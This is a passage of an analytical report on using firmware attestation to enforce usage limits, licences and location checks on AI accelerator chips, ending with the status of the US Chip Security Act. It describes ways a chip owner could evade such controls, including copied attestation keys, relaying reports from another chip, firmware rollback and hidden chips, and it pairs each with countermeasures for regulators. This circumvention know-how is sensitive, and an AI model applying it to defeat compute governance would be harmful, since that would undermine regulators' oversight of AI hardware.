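These numbers are invented, but the tradeoff is general. A long overlap gives a dishonest operator more time to use the bug, while a short one flags thousands of honest chips. The office could ask about every late chip if there were only 39, but it could not investigate thousands, so the few dishonest operators might escape notice.

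The office can remove the extra four weeks without flagging anyone else by giving chips on the old firmware, during the overlap, only an allowance that ends at the deadline. Updated chips get the full four weeks, so operators also have a reason to update early. Limiting the allowance doesn't help if the bug lets the operator ignore it, as in this example. The office would then need a short overlap and some way to act outside the chip, such as an inspection or a halt to new chip sales to that operator.

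The time owners have to update should also depend on the bug. A bug that disables the usage limit might justify a one-week deadline, even if many chips miss it and have to be sorted through. A bug that only lets an attacker crash the chip could wait two months. If the limit were built into silicon, there would be no update deadline to miss, but either bug would remain until owners replaced the chips.

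## What a valid report leaves unproved

Suppose an accelerator sends the licensing office the measurements 15, 25 and 8 with a valid signature over the office's random number. This shows only that somebody who could use the chip's attestation key signed those measurements after receiving the number. To conclude that a particular chip in a particular data centre is running approved firmware now, the office must also make assumptions about the firmware, the key, the machine and the owner that the signature can't prove.

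### The firmware after boot

The random number shows that the signature is recent, but the hashes date from the last boot and may be months old. If someone exploits a bug in layer 1 a week after boot and stops the usage count, the chip still reports 25 every time the office asks.

*An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025), a paper on trustworthy sensors, concludes that attestation at boot relies on nearly flawless code, which past experience gives little reason to expect. Its approach is to make the code smaller and simpler. That is harder for an accelerator's control firmware, which on the H100 accepts well over a thousand types of command from a driver that the operator may control.

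The H100's protection against changes to loaded firmware should stop an attacker from overwriting the code. But an attacker can still corrupt the data the code uses, such as the stored addresses that determine which code runs next.

Measuring the firmware again while it runs has a similar limit. *PDRIMA* (2025) describes a system for TrustZone, a protected mode in Arm processors. The system rehashes long-running programs at set intervals, compares each hash with the one taken when the program loaded, and logs the result. If the hashes differ, it can block the program's request or raise an alert. It hashes only the parts of memory that should never change, so it would miss an attack that corrupts only data.

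*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) also presents a design meant to detect such attacks. It puts a small measuring component in the application's memory and uses a recent Arm feature to stop the application from reading or changing that component. The component starts first, so ordinary attestation covers it, and then inspects and loads the application. While the application runs, the component can record the order in which pieces of the application's code execute, and a verifier can compare that order with the permitted paths. For this kind of frequent measurement, the design was roughly 30 to 55 times faster than putting the component in a separate process.

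The design is for phones and other edge devices, and it assumes the operating system's kernel can be trusted. An accelerator would need something equally trustworthy beneath layer 1, probably a separate security processor that could read layer 1's memory.

Restarting the chip is cruder but easier to build. Every layer loads again from its stored image, so changes that existed only in working memory disappear, and changes to the stored image appear in the next report. Compromised firmware could ignore an order to restart, so *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) uses a separate hardware timer. After each restart, the processor can set the time of the next one only once, and the timer then triggers that restart itself.

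*The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes a scheme for small connected devices in which a remote server controls when they reset. A device resets when its timer expires unless it has received a signed deferral ticket containing a random number that the device generated earlier. The licensing office could run such a server and refuse tickets to chips that missed a patch deadline. The timer would have to be inside the chip's package, because otherwise the owner could disconnect it.

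The office also needs evidence that the restart happened, which a TPM's reset count provides. For devices without a TPM, *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, describes another method. The device measures its reset code together with the verifier's challenge, stores the result where the reset will not erase it, resets, and returns the result.

Restarts help most against an intruder who had only one way in, such as a password that has since been changed. They barely affect an owner who can exploit the same bug minutes after every boot, so a restart constrains the owner only if it also installs a patch. A usage counter in silicon would avoid the problem if no firmware could write to it.

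### A copied key

A DICE signature is evidence of the firmware only while the key stays secret. The Trusted Computing Group warns in its hardware requirements for DICE that a device may be vulnerable to replay and impersonation if it leaks the CDI of authorised firmware.

On the example accelerator, the CDI is 47. An operator who had copied it could install any layer 1, use 47 to compute the secrets 10 and 11 that the approved layers would have had, and sign reports with their keys. The changed firmware would pass as approved. The damage and the repair depend on which secret leaked:

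| Copied secret | What the thief can forge | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2's secret, 11 | Reports under the existing certificates | Update any layer |
| Layer 1's secret, 10 | Also the measurement of layer 2 | Update layer 1 or layer 0 |
| CDI, 47 | Also the measurement of layer 1 | Update layer 0 |
| UDS, 42 | Every measurement, even after updates | Revoke the chip's identity certificate |

Updating layer 0 makes a leaked CDI obsolete only if the office also removes the old layer 0's measurement from its list. The office would then reject reports from every uncompromised chip that has not yet updated, so if only one chip's CDI has leaked, revoking that chip's certificates is less disruptive.

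Restarting the chip does not replace a stolen attestation key. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) states that the H100 generates this key deterministically at each full reset, so the same GPU with the same firmware should get the same key.

Erasing the CDI after use, or keeping it in a DICE Protection Environment, makes leaks less likely, but neither precaution protects against leaks at the factory. Nertney writes that NVIDIA destroys all copies of each H100's private identity key during manufacture, but an outsider can't verify this by examining the GPU.

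The office might become suspicious if it received answers under the same identity from two places at once, but a careful owner would use the copied key only to answer on behalf of the chip it came from.

### Components outside the report

A report is evidence only about the components it measures. An unmeasured component causes no mismatch, as with the boot logs that Lacko and Švenda studied. In a large AI system, that component may be outside the accelerator.

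*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports such a gap on a server with eight NVIDIA Blackwell B300 GPUs. The GPUs exchange data through two NVSwitch chips. The host's Fabric Manager software divides the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and sets the switches' routing tables before a tenant's virtual machine starts.

The tenant could verify the protected virtual machine and each GPU's report and confidential-computing mode. It could also see that the connections between its GPUs were healthy. But it could not include the Fabric Manager's program, its configuration or the routing tables in its attestation evidence, so it had to trust the host about where its traffic could go.

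The tests gave no sign that the host had misconfigured the switches. Two tenants could each see only their own two GPUs, and a pair of GPUs exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. The driver also reported that encryption was on for these links, which should limit what a wrong route could expose. But the tenant learned this from tests and status messages, and had no signed record of the routing.

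On Hopper, one tenant normally gets the whole group of connected GPUs, so no other tenant shares the switches. Gu and colleagues report that traffic between the GPUs is not encrypted in that mode. On Blackwell, several tenants can share the switches, which uses the hardware more efficiently but makes the routing tables more important. The tables would matter even more to an office that limited how many chips could work together, because eight valid GPU reports would not show which of the eight were connected.

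Yin and Wang propose moving the Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can be attested, and signing the routing tables. Until a vendor does something like this, they want platforms to disclose the dependency. The office could also require the manufacturer to list every processor and setting that can affect the rule, and have an outside reviewer compare that list with the measurements. A listed component that is missing from the report should cause a failure.

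### Connecting the report to the work

A valid report can come from a different accelerator than the one doing the work. An operator with two accelerators, one running approved firmware and one running firmware without a usage limit, could forward every attestation request from the office to the first and do all the work on the second. The office's random number doesn't prevent this, because the first chip produces a valid signature over it.

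The hospital that rents a GPU has a related problem. Its protected virtual machine runs on the server's main processor, sends data to the GPU and has full authority to configure it. Gu and colleagues therefore conclude that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, even if the GPU's own firmware is intact. Intel likewise says that a GPU alone is not a complete protected environment, and recommends what it calls composite attestation:

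1. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the main processor and from up to eight GPUs.
2. Intel's service checks the processor's evidence and, by default, sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service.
3. Intel returns both results in one signed document.

A document that contains both results doesn't prove that they came from the same machine, and Intel's documentation allows the GPU to be in a different server. The encrypted session between the virtual machine and the GPU has to link the two. If the measured software in the virtual machine accepts a session only with the GPU that signed the report, and sends the hospital's data only through that session, then the data goes to the GPU that passed the check.

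The industry is building this connection into hardware under the name trusted I/O. The main processor checks a device's identity and measurements over SPDM and then encrypts the link to it. The device may access the virtual machine's protected memory only after the virtual machine has accepted the evidence. Gu and colleagues note that initial support for device authentication and link encryption reached the Linux kernel in version 6.19, in February 2026, and that more will follow.

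The licensing office instead needs to connect a chip's report to that chip's own computation. Layer 2 could include its running count in each signed report, and the office could encrypt each month's allowance so that only the chip that signed the report could use it, which would stop an operator from passing the allowance to another chip. This still would not constrain the second accelerator in the example, whose firmware ignores allowances. The office has to know that the second chip exists and demand a report from it too.

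### Location and unreported chips

A signed list of firmware hashes contains no evidence of where a chip is. A chip that moves to another country keeps the same keys and produces the same report.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) estimates location from network delays. A signal in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of about 100 km. If a computer at a known location gets a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, the machine that replied must be within 79 km. Measurements from many such computers narrow the area further. With 168 of them, the method placed a rented B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested.

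A quick reply shows that a machine is near a given place, because the host can't make a signal travel faster than light. The host can delay its reply, however, so a slow reply doesn't show that the machine is somewhere else.

The machine that replies may also be only a relay. Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint of the GPU's internal timing rules this out. That seems too optimistic, because in the B200 test the network probes timed a reply from an open port on the server, while the fingerprint came from a separate program on the GPU. A nearby server could answer the probes while the GPU was far away.

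To prove its location, the chip itself would have to answer the timed challenge quickly. A signature that took 209 milliseconds, as a quote from the hardware TPM described earlier does, would widen the possible radius by about 20,900 km, more than halfway around the Earth. The chip would instead have to send a short, fast reply that only it could compute, then sign a record of the exchange.

No measurement of reported chips can rule out unreported ones. If an operator has 10,000 registered accelerators and 500 hidden ones, all 10,000 reports can be true. The office would have to compare the registered identities with production and sales records, then look for the missing chips, for example through site visits. A usage limit built into the silicon would still apply to a hidden chip if the chip stopped working without a renewed allowance. A firmware limit would too, as long as nobody had replaced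 the firmware.

### An owner who can open the chip

NVIDIA's threat model for the H100, which sets out the attacks the product should withstand, includes software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as using a device to read traffic on the PCIe connection or the memory bus. It excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its circuits, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

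This boundary is reasonable for a hospital that rents a GPU from a large cloud company, because the company has a reputation to protect and its staff can't easily take GPUs to a laboratory. The owner of the example accelerator can easily take chips to a laboratory, may have thousands of identical ones to practise on, and can afford to ruin many of them.

The threat models for main processors exclude more. University researchers used physical access to the memory bus to defeat confidential computing on recent servers. In October 2025, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that such attacks remain outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) also acknowledged that earlier attacks of this kind could expose attestation keys.

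According to a later Intel technical paper (2026), Intel's memory protection is meant, against software attacks, to keep data secret, detect changes and prevent an attacker from restoring old contents. Against physical attacks, it provides only partial secrecy, does not prevent an attacker from restoring old contents, and detects changes partially in one mode and not at all in the other.

Nertney lists listening devices on the memory bus among the threats the design of NVIDIA's H100 should withstand, but leaves the protection of the virtual machine's memory to the processor vendors. Intel and AMD have both said they do not fully provide it. A customer who relies on NVIDIA's threat model therefore also has to read the processor vendor's, and assume the weaker protection wherever the two overlap.

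Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to understand how well a platform is physically protected, and suggests that owners use certificates to show which machines they control. This helps the hospital, which may trust the security of a well-known cloud company's buildings. But the licensing office suspects the owner, so a certificate would only confirm that the suspect controls the machine.

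The example accelerator could avoid the memory-bus problem by keeping all its keys, firmware and counts inside the package, so that the owner would have to open the package to attack it. If the limit were in firmware, an owner who extracted the attestation key could hide replacement firmware, provided they could also get past secure boot. If the limit were in silicon, the same owner could lie about the chip but would still have to alter its circuits to remove the limit.

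### Enclosures, inspections and samples

A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the chip with sensors and erases its secrets if somebody breaks in. An attempt to steal the key that might have gone unnoticed can then leave the chip unresponsive. The sensors need power at all times, including during shipping, and a false alarm could disable an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The enclosure also has to let out the heat of a chip that may use a kilowatt or more. A tamper-evident seal is much cheaper, but it helps only if somebody inspects it.

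Inspections can find broken seals, swapped boards and chips that are not in the office's records. They are less reliable at detecting that the owner extracted a key without visible damage, or extracted one from a chip and then declared the chip broken. The office should therefore collect failed chips or witness their destruction. It could also bring its own equipment and request reports over a direct cable, which would rule out a relay in another building.

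The office can't examine every chip closely, but a random sample can reveal widespread cheating. Suppose it inspects 300 of the 10,000 accelerators and recognises every altered chip it sees. If the owner has altered 100, the office has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the owner has altered only ten, the chance is about 26%. Sampling therefore suits a rule that an owner would gain from breaking only by altering many chips. The owner must not be able to predict or influence which chips are selected.

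Giving each chip its own secret also makes large-scale cheating more expensive, because an owner with 1,000 chips would have to extract a key from each one by hand instead of extracting a single shared key. None of these measures makes physical attacks impossible, so the office would have to judge whether an attack would cost the owner more than they would gain from unlimited computation.

### What remains against each attacker

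Vendors sometimes fix flaws outside their threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that required physical access, and AMD released a fix anyway as an extra layer of defence. Flaws within threat models also occur. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes one that could have let a host administrator compromise protected virtual machines on some recent processors. The table therefore assumes that the office requires current firmware and that the root of trust has no known, unpatched flaw. It also assumes that a state can pressure the manufacturer.

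| Attacker | What a valid report still shows | What the office needs besides the report |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Approved firmware loaded at the last boot, so the intruder has not replaced the stored image | Restarts, patches and measurement at run time |
| Host administrator | A genuine chip with approved firmware at boot answered the request, though perhaps not the chip doing the work | A report from every registered chip, tied to its allowance and its session with the host |
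| Owner with physical access | Somebody with the chip's key answered; this is good evidence about the firmware only if extracting the key costs more than it is worth | Tamper resistance, inspections, random samples and a count of all chips |
| State | Very little alone, because the state may be able to obtain keys, false certificates or hidden chips | Independent evidence from the factory, the supply chain and the sites |

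## Verifying rules on AI chips through firmware attestation

A regulator that licenses chip exports, or a state that has signed a treaty about AI, usually cares about one function in a chip's firmware. This might be a licence check that stops the chip when its allowance runs out, a record of how much computation the chip has done, or code that answers timed signals so that others can estimate the chip's location. The regulator or state wants evidence that every exported or declared chip still runs firmware containing that function.

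Attestation makes the results of these jobs more trustworthy, although it does none of them itself. An owner who can replace the firmware can put any number in a usage record. If the record must be signed with a key that only approved firmware can derive, the owner has to steal the key or compromise the firmware before falsifying it.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two ways to use this. In "verification", the chip's user makes a claim, such as how much computation a training run used, and somebody else checks it without seeing sensitive data, which can reveal a broken rule. An "operating licence" can instead stop the chip, and works like the monthly allowance in the running example.

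### Detecting a breach and preventing one

If the owner of the example accelerator installs unapproved firmware the day after a monthly report, the licensing office learns of it up to a month later, when the owner has already used the extra computation. The owner may even avoid detection by restarting into the approved firmware just before the next report, because a report covers only the current boot.

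Random requests make this much riskier. Suppose the office sends each chip 30 requests a month at random times and requires each answer before the chip could restart. An owner who runs unapproved firmware on one chip for 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of avoiding detection on all 30 requests. If the owner runs it for only 1% of the time, the chance rises to about 74%, but an owner who did this on 100 chips would almost certainly get caught. The office could also require each report to include a hardware count of restarts, like the one in a TPM's quote, and ask about any restarts the owner hasn't explained.

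Detecting tampering is enough if the chips' owner fears the consequences of being caught. A company that wants to buy more chips probably does, but a state that has decided to leave a treaty may not, and it would already have the chips. Petrie and Aarne make a similar distinction in their proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). They consider it sufficient for large-scale tampering to leave traces when the goal is to verify how a chip has been used. They want stronger protection when the goal is to guarantee future use: an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can reach its keys or bypass the rule.

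### Three designs for the same usage limit

The office's usage limit could work in any of these ways:

- **Silicon.** A fixed circuit counts the computation and accepts a month's allowance only if the office has signed it for that chip.
- **Attested firmware.** Layer 2 counts the computation, and the office checks the measurements of all three layers.
- **Key release.** Layer 2 counts the computation, but the chip also needs a key that the office gives only to approved firmware.

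Key release works only if the key unlocks something the owner needs. A key that only unlocked layer 2 wouldn't enforce the limit, because an owner who wants to escape the limit would willingly run without layer 2. One candidate is the connection between chips, since training a large model requires many accelerators to exchange data. If the link hardware accepts only encrypted traffic, a chip without the current link key can still calculate alone but can't join the cluster.

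The exchange could go like this:

1. The chip sends a report with a public encryption key derived from layer 2's secret.
2. The office checks the certificates and measurements, then encrypts the month's link key to that public key.
3. Layer 2 decrypts the link key and loads it into the link hardware, which never gives it back and erases it at every reset.

In the toy calculation, layer 2's secret is 11 with the approved patch and 71 with the signed build that lacks the usage limit, so that build can't decrypt a link key meant for the approved firmware. The sealing secret was 69 for both builds, so the office must not use it for this purpose.

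| Event | Silicon | Attested firmware | Key release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds a bug in the limit | The bug remains until owners replace the chips | The manufacturer issues a patch, and the office stops accepting the old measurement | The manufacturer issues a patch, and the office stops sending keys to the old version |
| The rule changes | Only new chips can follow it, unless the change fits in the signed allowance | Owners install new firmware | Owners install new firmware to get the next key |
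| The owner replaces the firmware | The limit still works | The chip keeps running, and a later report reveals the change | The chip loses its link key at the reset and can't get another |
| The owner opens the chip | The owner has to alter circuits | The owner can extract secrets and forge reports | The owner can extract secrets and obtain link keys |
| The chip loses contact with the office | It stops when the allowance ends | Approved firmware stops when the allowance ends, but replaced firmware keeps running | It leaves the cluster when the link key expires |

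The silicon design allows some changes after manufacture, because the office can put numbers such as the limit and the expiry date in the signed allowance. The office can then halve the limit without new hardware, but replacing a monthly limit on operations with a limit of 1,000 chips per cluster would probably require new hardware.

Checking allowances in silicon also helps against an owner who can read the chip's contents in a laboratory. The circuit uses the office's public key, so the check needs no secret that the owner could extract. But anyone who steals the office's private key could forge allowances that every chip would accept. The manufacturer would therefore have to include several public keys from the start, with fuses to revoke them, as Caliptra does for firmware signatures.

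If an owner can use a bug to stop the count while approved firmware is running, the chip keeps its link key until the key expires or the chip restarts. The office can withhold the next key but can't take back the current one. If keys last 30 days, an owner who breaks off contact can use the cluster for up to another 30 days. A shorter expiry reduces that time, but it also gives an honest data centre less time to restore a broken connection to the office. If keys last one day, a failed server at the office could stop thousands of chips in honest data centres by the next morning.

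Key release seems the best of these designs against an owner who may replace the firmware but can't easily attack the package. It keeps the rule updatable and makes replacement firmware much less useful. It still needs some fixed silicon, because the link hardware must reject unencrypted traffic whatever firmware the chip runs. It is hardly better than attested firmware against an owner who can extract secrets from many chips.

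### A security module on every chip

CNAS proposes something close to key release. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would contain a hardened security module that stops the chip from working unless it has valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence. If someone found a flaw in the firmware, users would have to install the patch.

That last claim holds only if the owner's licence to use the chip also expires. A chip that has lost contact with the outside can't detect that its firmware is out of date, so the module couldn't otherwise force an update.

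CNAS believes that much of the necessary technology is already widespread and that physical security is the main technical challenge. It estimates that the leading firms would need 18 months to four years to do the work. In the meantime, it suggests using firmware updates to add an early form of licence to chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling. The next stage would be chips that show visible signs of tampering, for sites that inspectors can visit occasionally. Later chips would resist tampering well enough to make inspections less necessary.

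The first stage is weakest where CNAS wants to use it, because a smuggler may be able to roll the chip back to a firmware release without the licence. CNAS presents this stage only as an extra precaution for exports that are already planned, and it is reasonable for that purpose.

The report distinguishes minimally adversarial settings, where owners have little reason to cheat, from covertly adversarial ones, where they cheat if they expect to get away with it, and openly adversarial ones, where they don't care about being caught. Attested firmware on today's chips may be enough for a cloud company with a reputation to lose. Covert cheating also calls for inspections and evidence of tampering. Attestation does little against open cheating because the owner accepts being found out, so the limit has to hold without the owner's cooperation.

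CNAS also wants the US government to reward chipmakers for this work. For example, the Commerce Department could promise not to extend export controls to new countries if a company's chips have specified security features. It could then grant licences for riskier destinations as those features improve. Public prizes could encourage outsiders to look for flaws.

### A separate processor for the rule

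Petrie and Aarne prefer not to depend on the accelerator's own firmware. Their flexHEG design puts a "guarantee processor" inside a secure enclosure that protects against physical tampering. This processor monitors how the accelerator is used and checks whether the rules are followed. Its design would be open source so that outsiders could examine it for back doors.

Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to add these functions. Building them into the accelerator gives the best security and access to data. Retrofitting separate components is faster, but those components may be easier for an attacker to disconnect. Changing firmware or other software is fastest. For firmware, they suggest making an accelerator's next licence depend on auditors having received evidence that its owner followed the rules. They warn that auditors may find it harder to confirm how firmware behaves on a proprietary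 chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor.

In their "interlock" version, the guarantee processor sits directly in the accelerator's data path, possibly in a modified network controller, so it can check the work without trusting what happens inside the accelerator. The office would still need attestation, but it would check the firmware of a small, open processor instead of the far larger firmware of a GPU. A bug in the GPU's control firmware would no longer be enough to escape the rule.

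The design accepts an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have authorised it. Different kinds of update can require different parties, and an update can change the rules for approving later ones. If two of three parties can approve a change to those rules, they can remove the third party's say over future updates. A treaty should probably require unanimity for rule changes, even if it lets a majority approve ordinary patches.

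Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be acceptable in typical cases, 5% where regulation demands it, and 20% with high-level support. They want the system to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Fully integrated hardware would probably miss that target, given their estimate of how long changes to silicon take, so retrofits look more realistic.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which draws on an interdisciplinary workshop. They see similar uses for such mechanisms, including reporting the amount of computation and the location of a training cluster, but treat how to build them robustly as an open question.

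An agreement between rival states is harder to verify than a domestic rule. Petrie and Aarne note that a cloud provider might serve as a trusted intermediary inside one country, but that no single party may be acceptable to all sides of a treaty. In their report for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues expect states and companies to resist mutual inspection of chip production. Without such inspection, a treaty partner couldn't rule out copied secrets or hidden circuits, so a valid signature from the other side's chips would prove little. A retrofitted guarantee processor could help, because both sides could watch its manufacture without seeing how the accelerator is made.

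### Back doors, switches and dependence

Chipmakers object that such mechanisms would make their products less secure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes NVIDIA's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares today's proposals with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

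The comparison is useful, but the episode is better evidence that determined users can evade a mandatory mechanism than that intruders will exploit it. The researcher, Matt Blaze, showed that users could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. The center, however, describes the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access through the back door.

CNAS replies that its proposals need neither secret monitoring nor a back door, because the user helps make a claim that others can check. Petrie and Aarne rely on open designs that third parties can verify. These replies are fairly convincing for attestation alone, because a signed report gives the office information but no way to stop or control the chip. The code that answers requests could still contain a bug, and the manufacturer could still abuse its power to sign firmware, though it already has that power.

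The replies are less convincing for licences. A licence that expires is a disabling switch, because the office can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. An owner has good reason to worry about an outage, a stolen key or a political dispute. The designers can make the switch harder to misuse, for example by letting any of several offices renew a licence or by slowing a chip down before stopping it. Both measures also help an owner who wants to keep using a chip against the rules. If several offices can renew a licence, for instance, the owner needs only one sympathetic office.

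Buyers outside the United States also worry about depending on an American vendor. The US government could pressure NVIDIA, which vouches for both its GPUs and their firmware. A foreign hospital might accept this, but a foreign government might not want an American company to decide whether its national data centre keeps running. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's opposition to the current American bills. Joint approval of firmware and a shared root would reduce the dependence, but buyers would still have to trust the vendor's silicon.

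The industry also doubts that the mechanisms would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA's representatives were more positive in private, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review interview. Representative Bill Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

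Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, and NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment. The remark also concerned tracking, which is easier than verifying the firmware on a chip whose owner is unwilling. Still, NVIDIA attests its customers' GPUs daily, so it is hard to argue that routine reports are infeasible.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Reporting to outsiders is voluntary today. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which includes attestation, runs only where the operator installs it. NVIDIA has confirmed, as Newsroom America also reports, that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

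The US Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on exported AI chips. As of 5 December 2026, it is not yet law, but it is close. In mid-July, the sponsors of the Senate's annual defence bill planned to include it along with two other chip export bills (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By late August, all three were in the Senate's version, and conservative groups were pressing House leaders to accept them (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026).

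On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed and expects the final text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

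The requirements have become looser over time. The Senate bill as introduced gave exporters 180 days to add location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. A text from August 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allowed a year but still required it.

The version that Representative Huizenga of Michigan offered for the House defence bill in June 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose from a menu (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)). A "chip security mechanism" can be any of these:

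- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic "attestations" by a US-headquartered or otherwise reliable company that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks in which the chip answers a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
- another method, or a combination, that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

Here, "attestations" are a company's declarations about its stock of chips, not reports that chips sign about their firmware. The two companion bills restrict sales of advanced chips and of the equipment for making them. As publicly described so far, none of the three bills would require a chip to prove which firmware it runs.

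The Commerce Department could nevertheless end up requiring firmware attestation. A location check that runs in firmware can be trusted only if the firmware can be, and the June text calls for "secure" mechanisms but doesn't specify how to show that they are secure. Measured boot is an obvious way to do that. The text also doesn't direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so the security features already in the chips matter more.

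Some of its other limits fit firmware attestation less well. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States, so they would do little for a treaty that required equal treatment. They also exclude ordinary processors, which run the driver that supplies a GPU's firmware, and most network switch chips. The switches were the part of the Blackwell server that Yin and Wang's tenant could not check.

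One clause prevents anyone from reading the Act as directing the department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, but a manufacturer could still add one by choice. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, overstates this protection when it cites the clause to claim that the Act "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. Anyone who breached the Act would violate US export-control law and could be punished, but a smuggled chip could keep working.

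The timetable is slow compared with the pace of AI development. If the president signed the June text at the end of December 2026, the department would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue final rules by the end of 2027. It would have to complete a first study of stronger mechanisms, including tamper protection, by the end of 2028, and could then take up to two more years to require them. It could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and ordinary export controls had failed to deal with foreign rivals' chips.

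*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises these delays and points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner might move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the June text has the same weakness. Sending requests to the chips at random times would partly fix it, since an owner can't prepare for a request that may come at any time.

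### What a mandate would have to specify

A law that required only "firmware attestation" would leave the most important choices to the manufacturer. NVIDIA's existing service would arguably satisfy it, although the customer decides whether to take part and NVIDIA decides which firmware is good.

The mandate would first have to specify who holds the root keys. For an American export rule, the manufacturer's root key may be enough, because the regulator can inspect the company and punish it. The regulator should also receive a list of the identities of all exported chips. For a treaty, several parties should share control of the signing key.

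For reference values, the mandate should specify who approves each release, who checks it against the source code, and who can provisionally approve an urgent patch. It should also list the components and settings that a report must cover.

How often chips should report depends on how much damage an owner could do between reports. A monthly licence, with requests at random times in between, seems a sensible start. Some data centres, especially military ones, won't accept a live connection. The regulator could deliver a random number to such a site by hand and collect the signed answer a week later, but that would show only that the chip ran approved firmware at some moment during the week, so these sites would need more inspections.

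Finally, the mandate has to state what happens when a report fails or is missing. The June text allows owners a reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism before anyone has to notify the Commerce Department, which is fair, since most failures will be innocent. But an owner must not be better off withholding a report than sending one that fails. If 0.5% of 10,000 unaltered chips miss a report each month, the office has 50 missing reports to explain, and an owner with ten altered chips can disconnect them from the network and pass them off as more of the same. A chip that misses two reports in a row should therefore lose its licence, if it has one, until an inspector has seen it.
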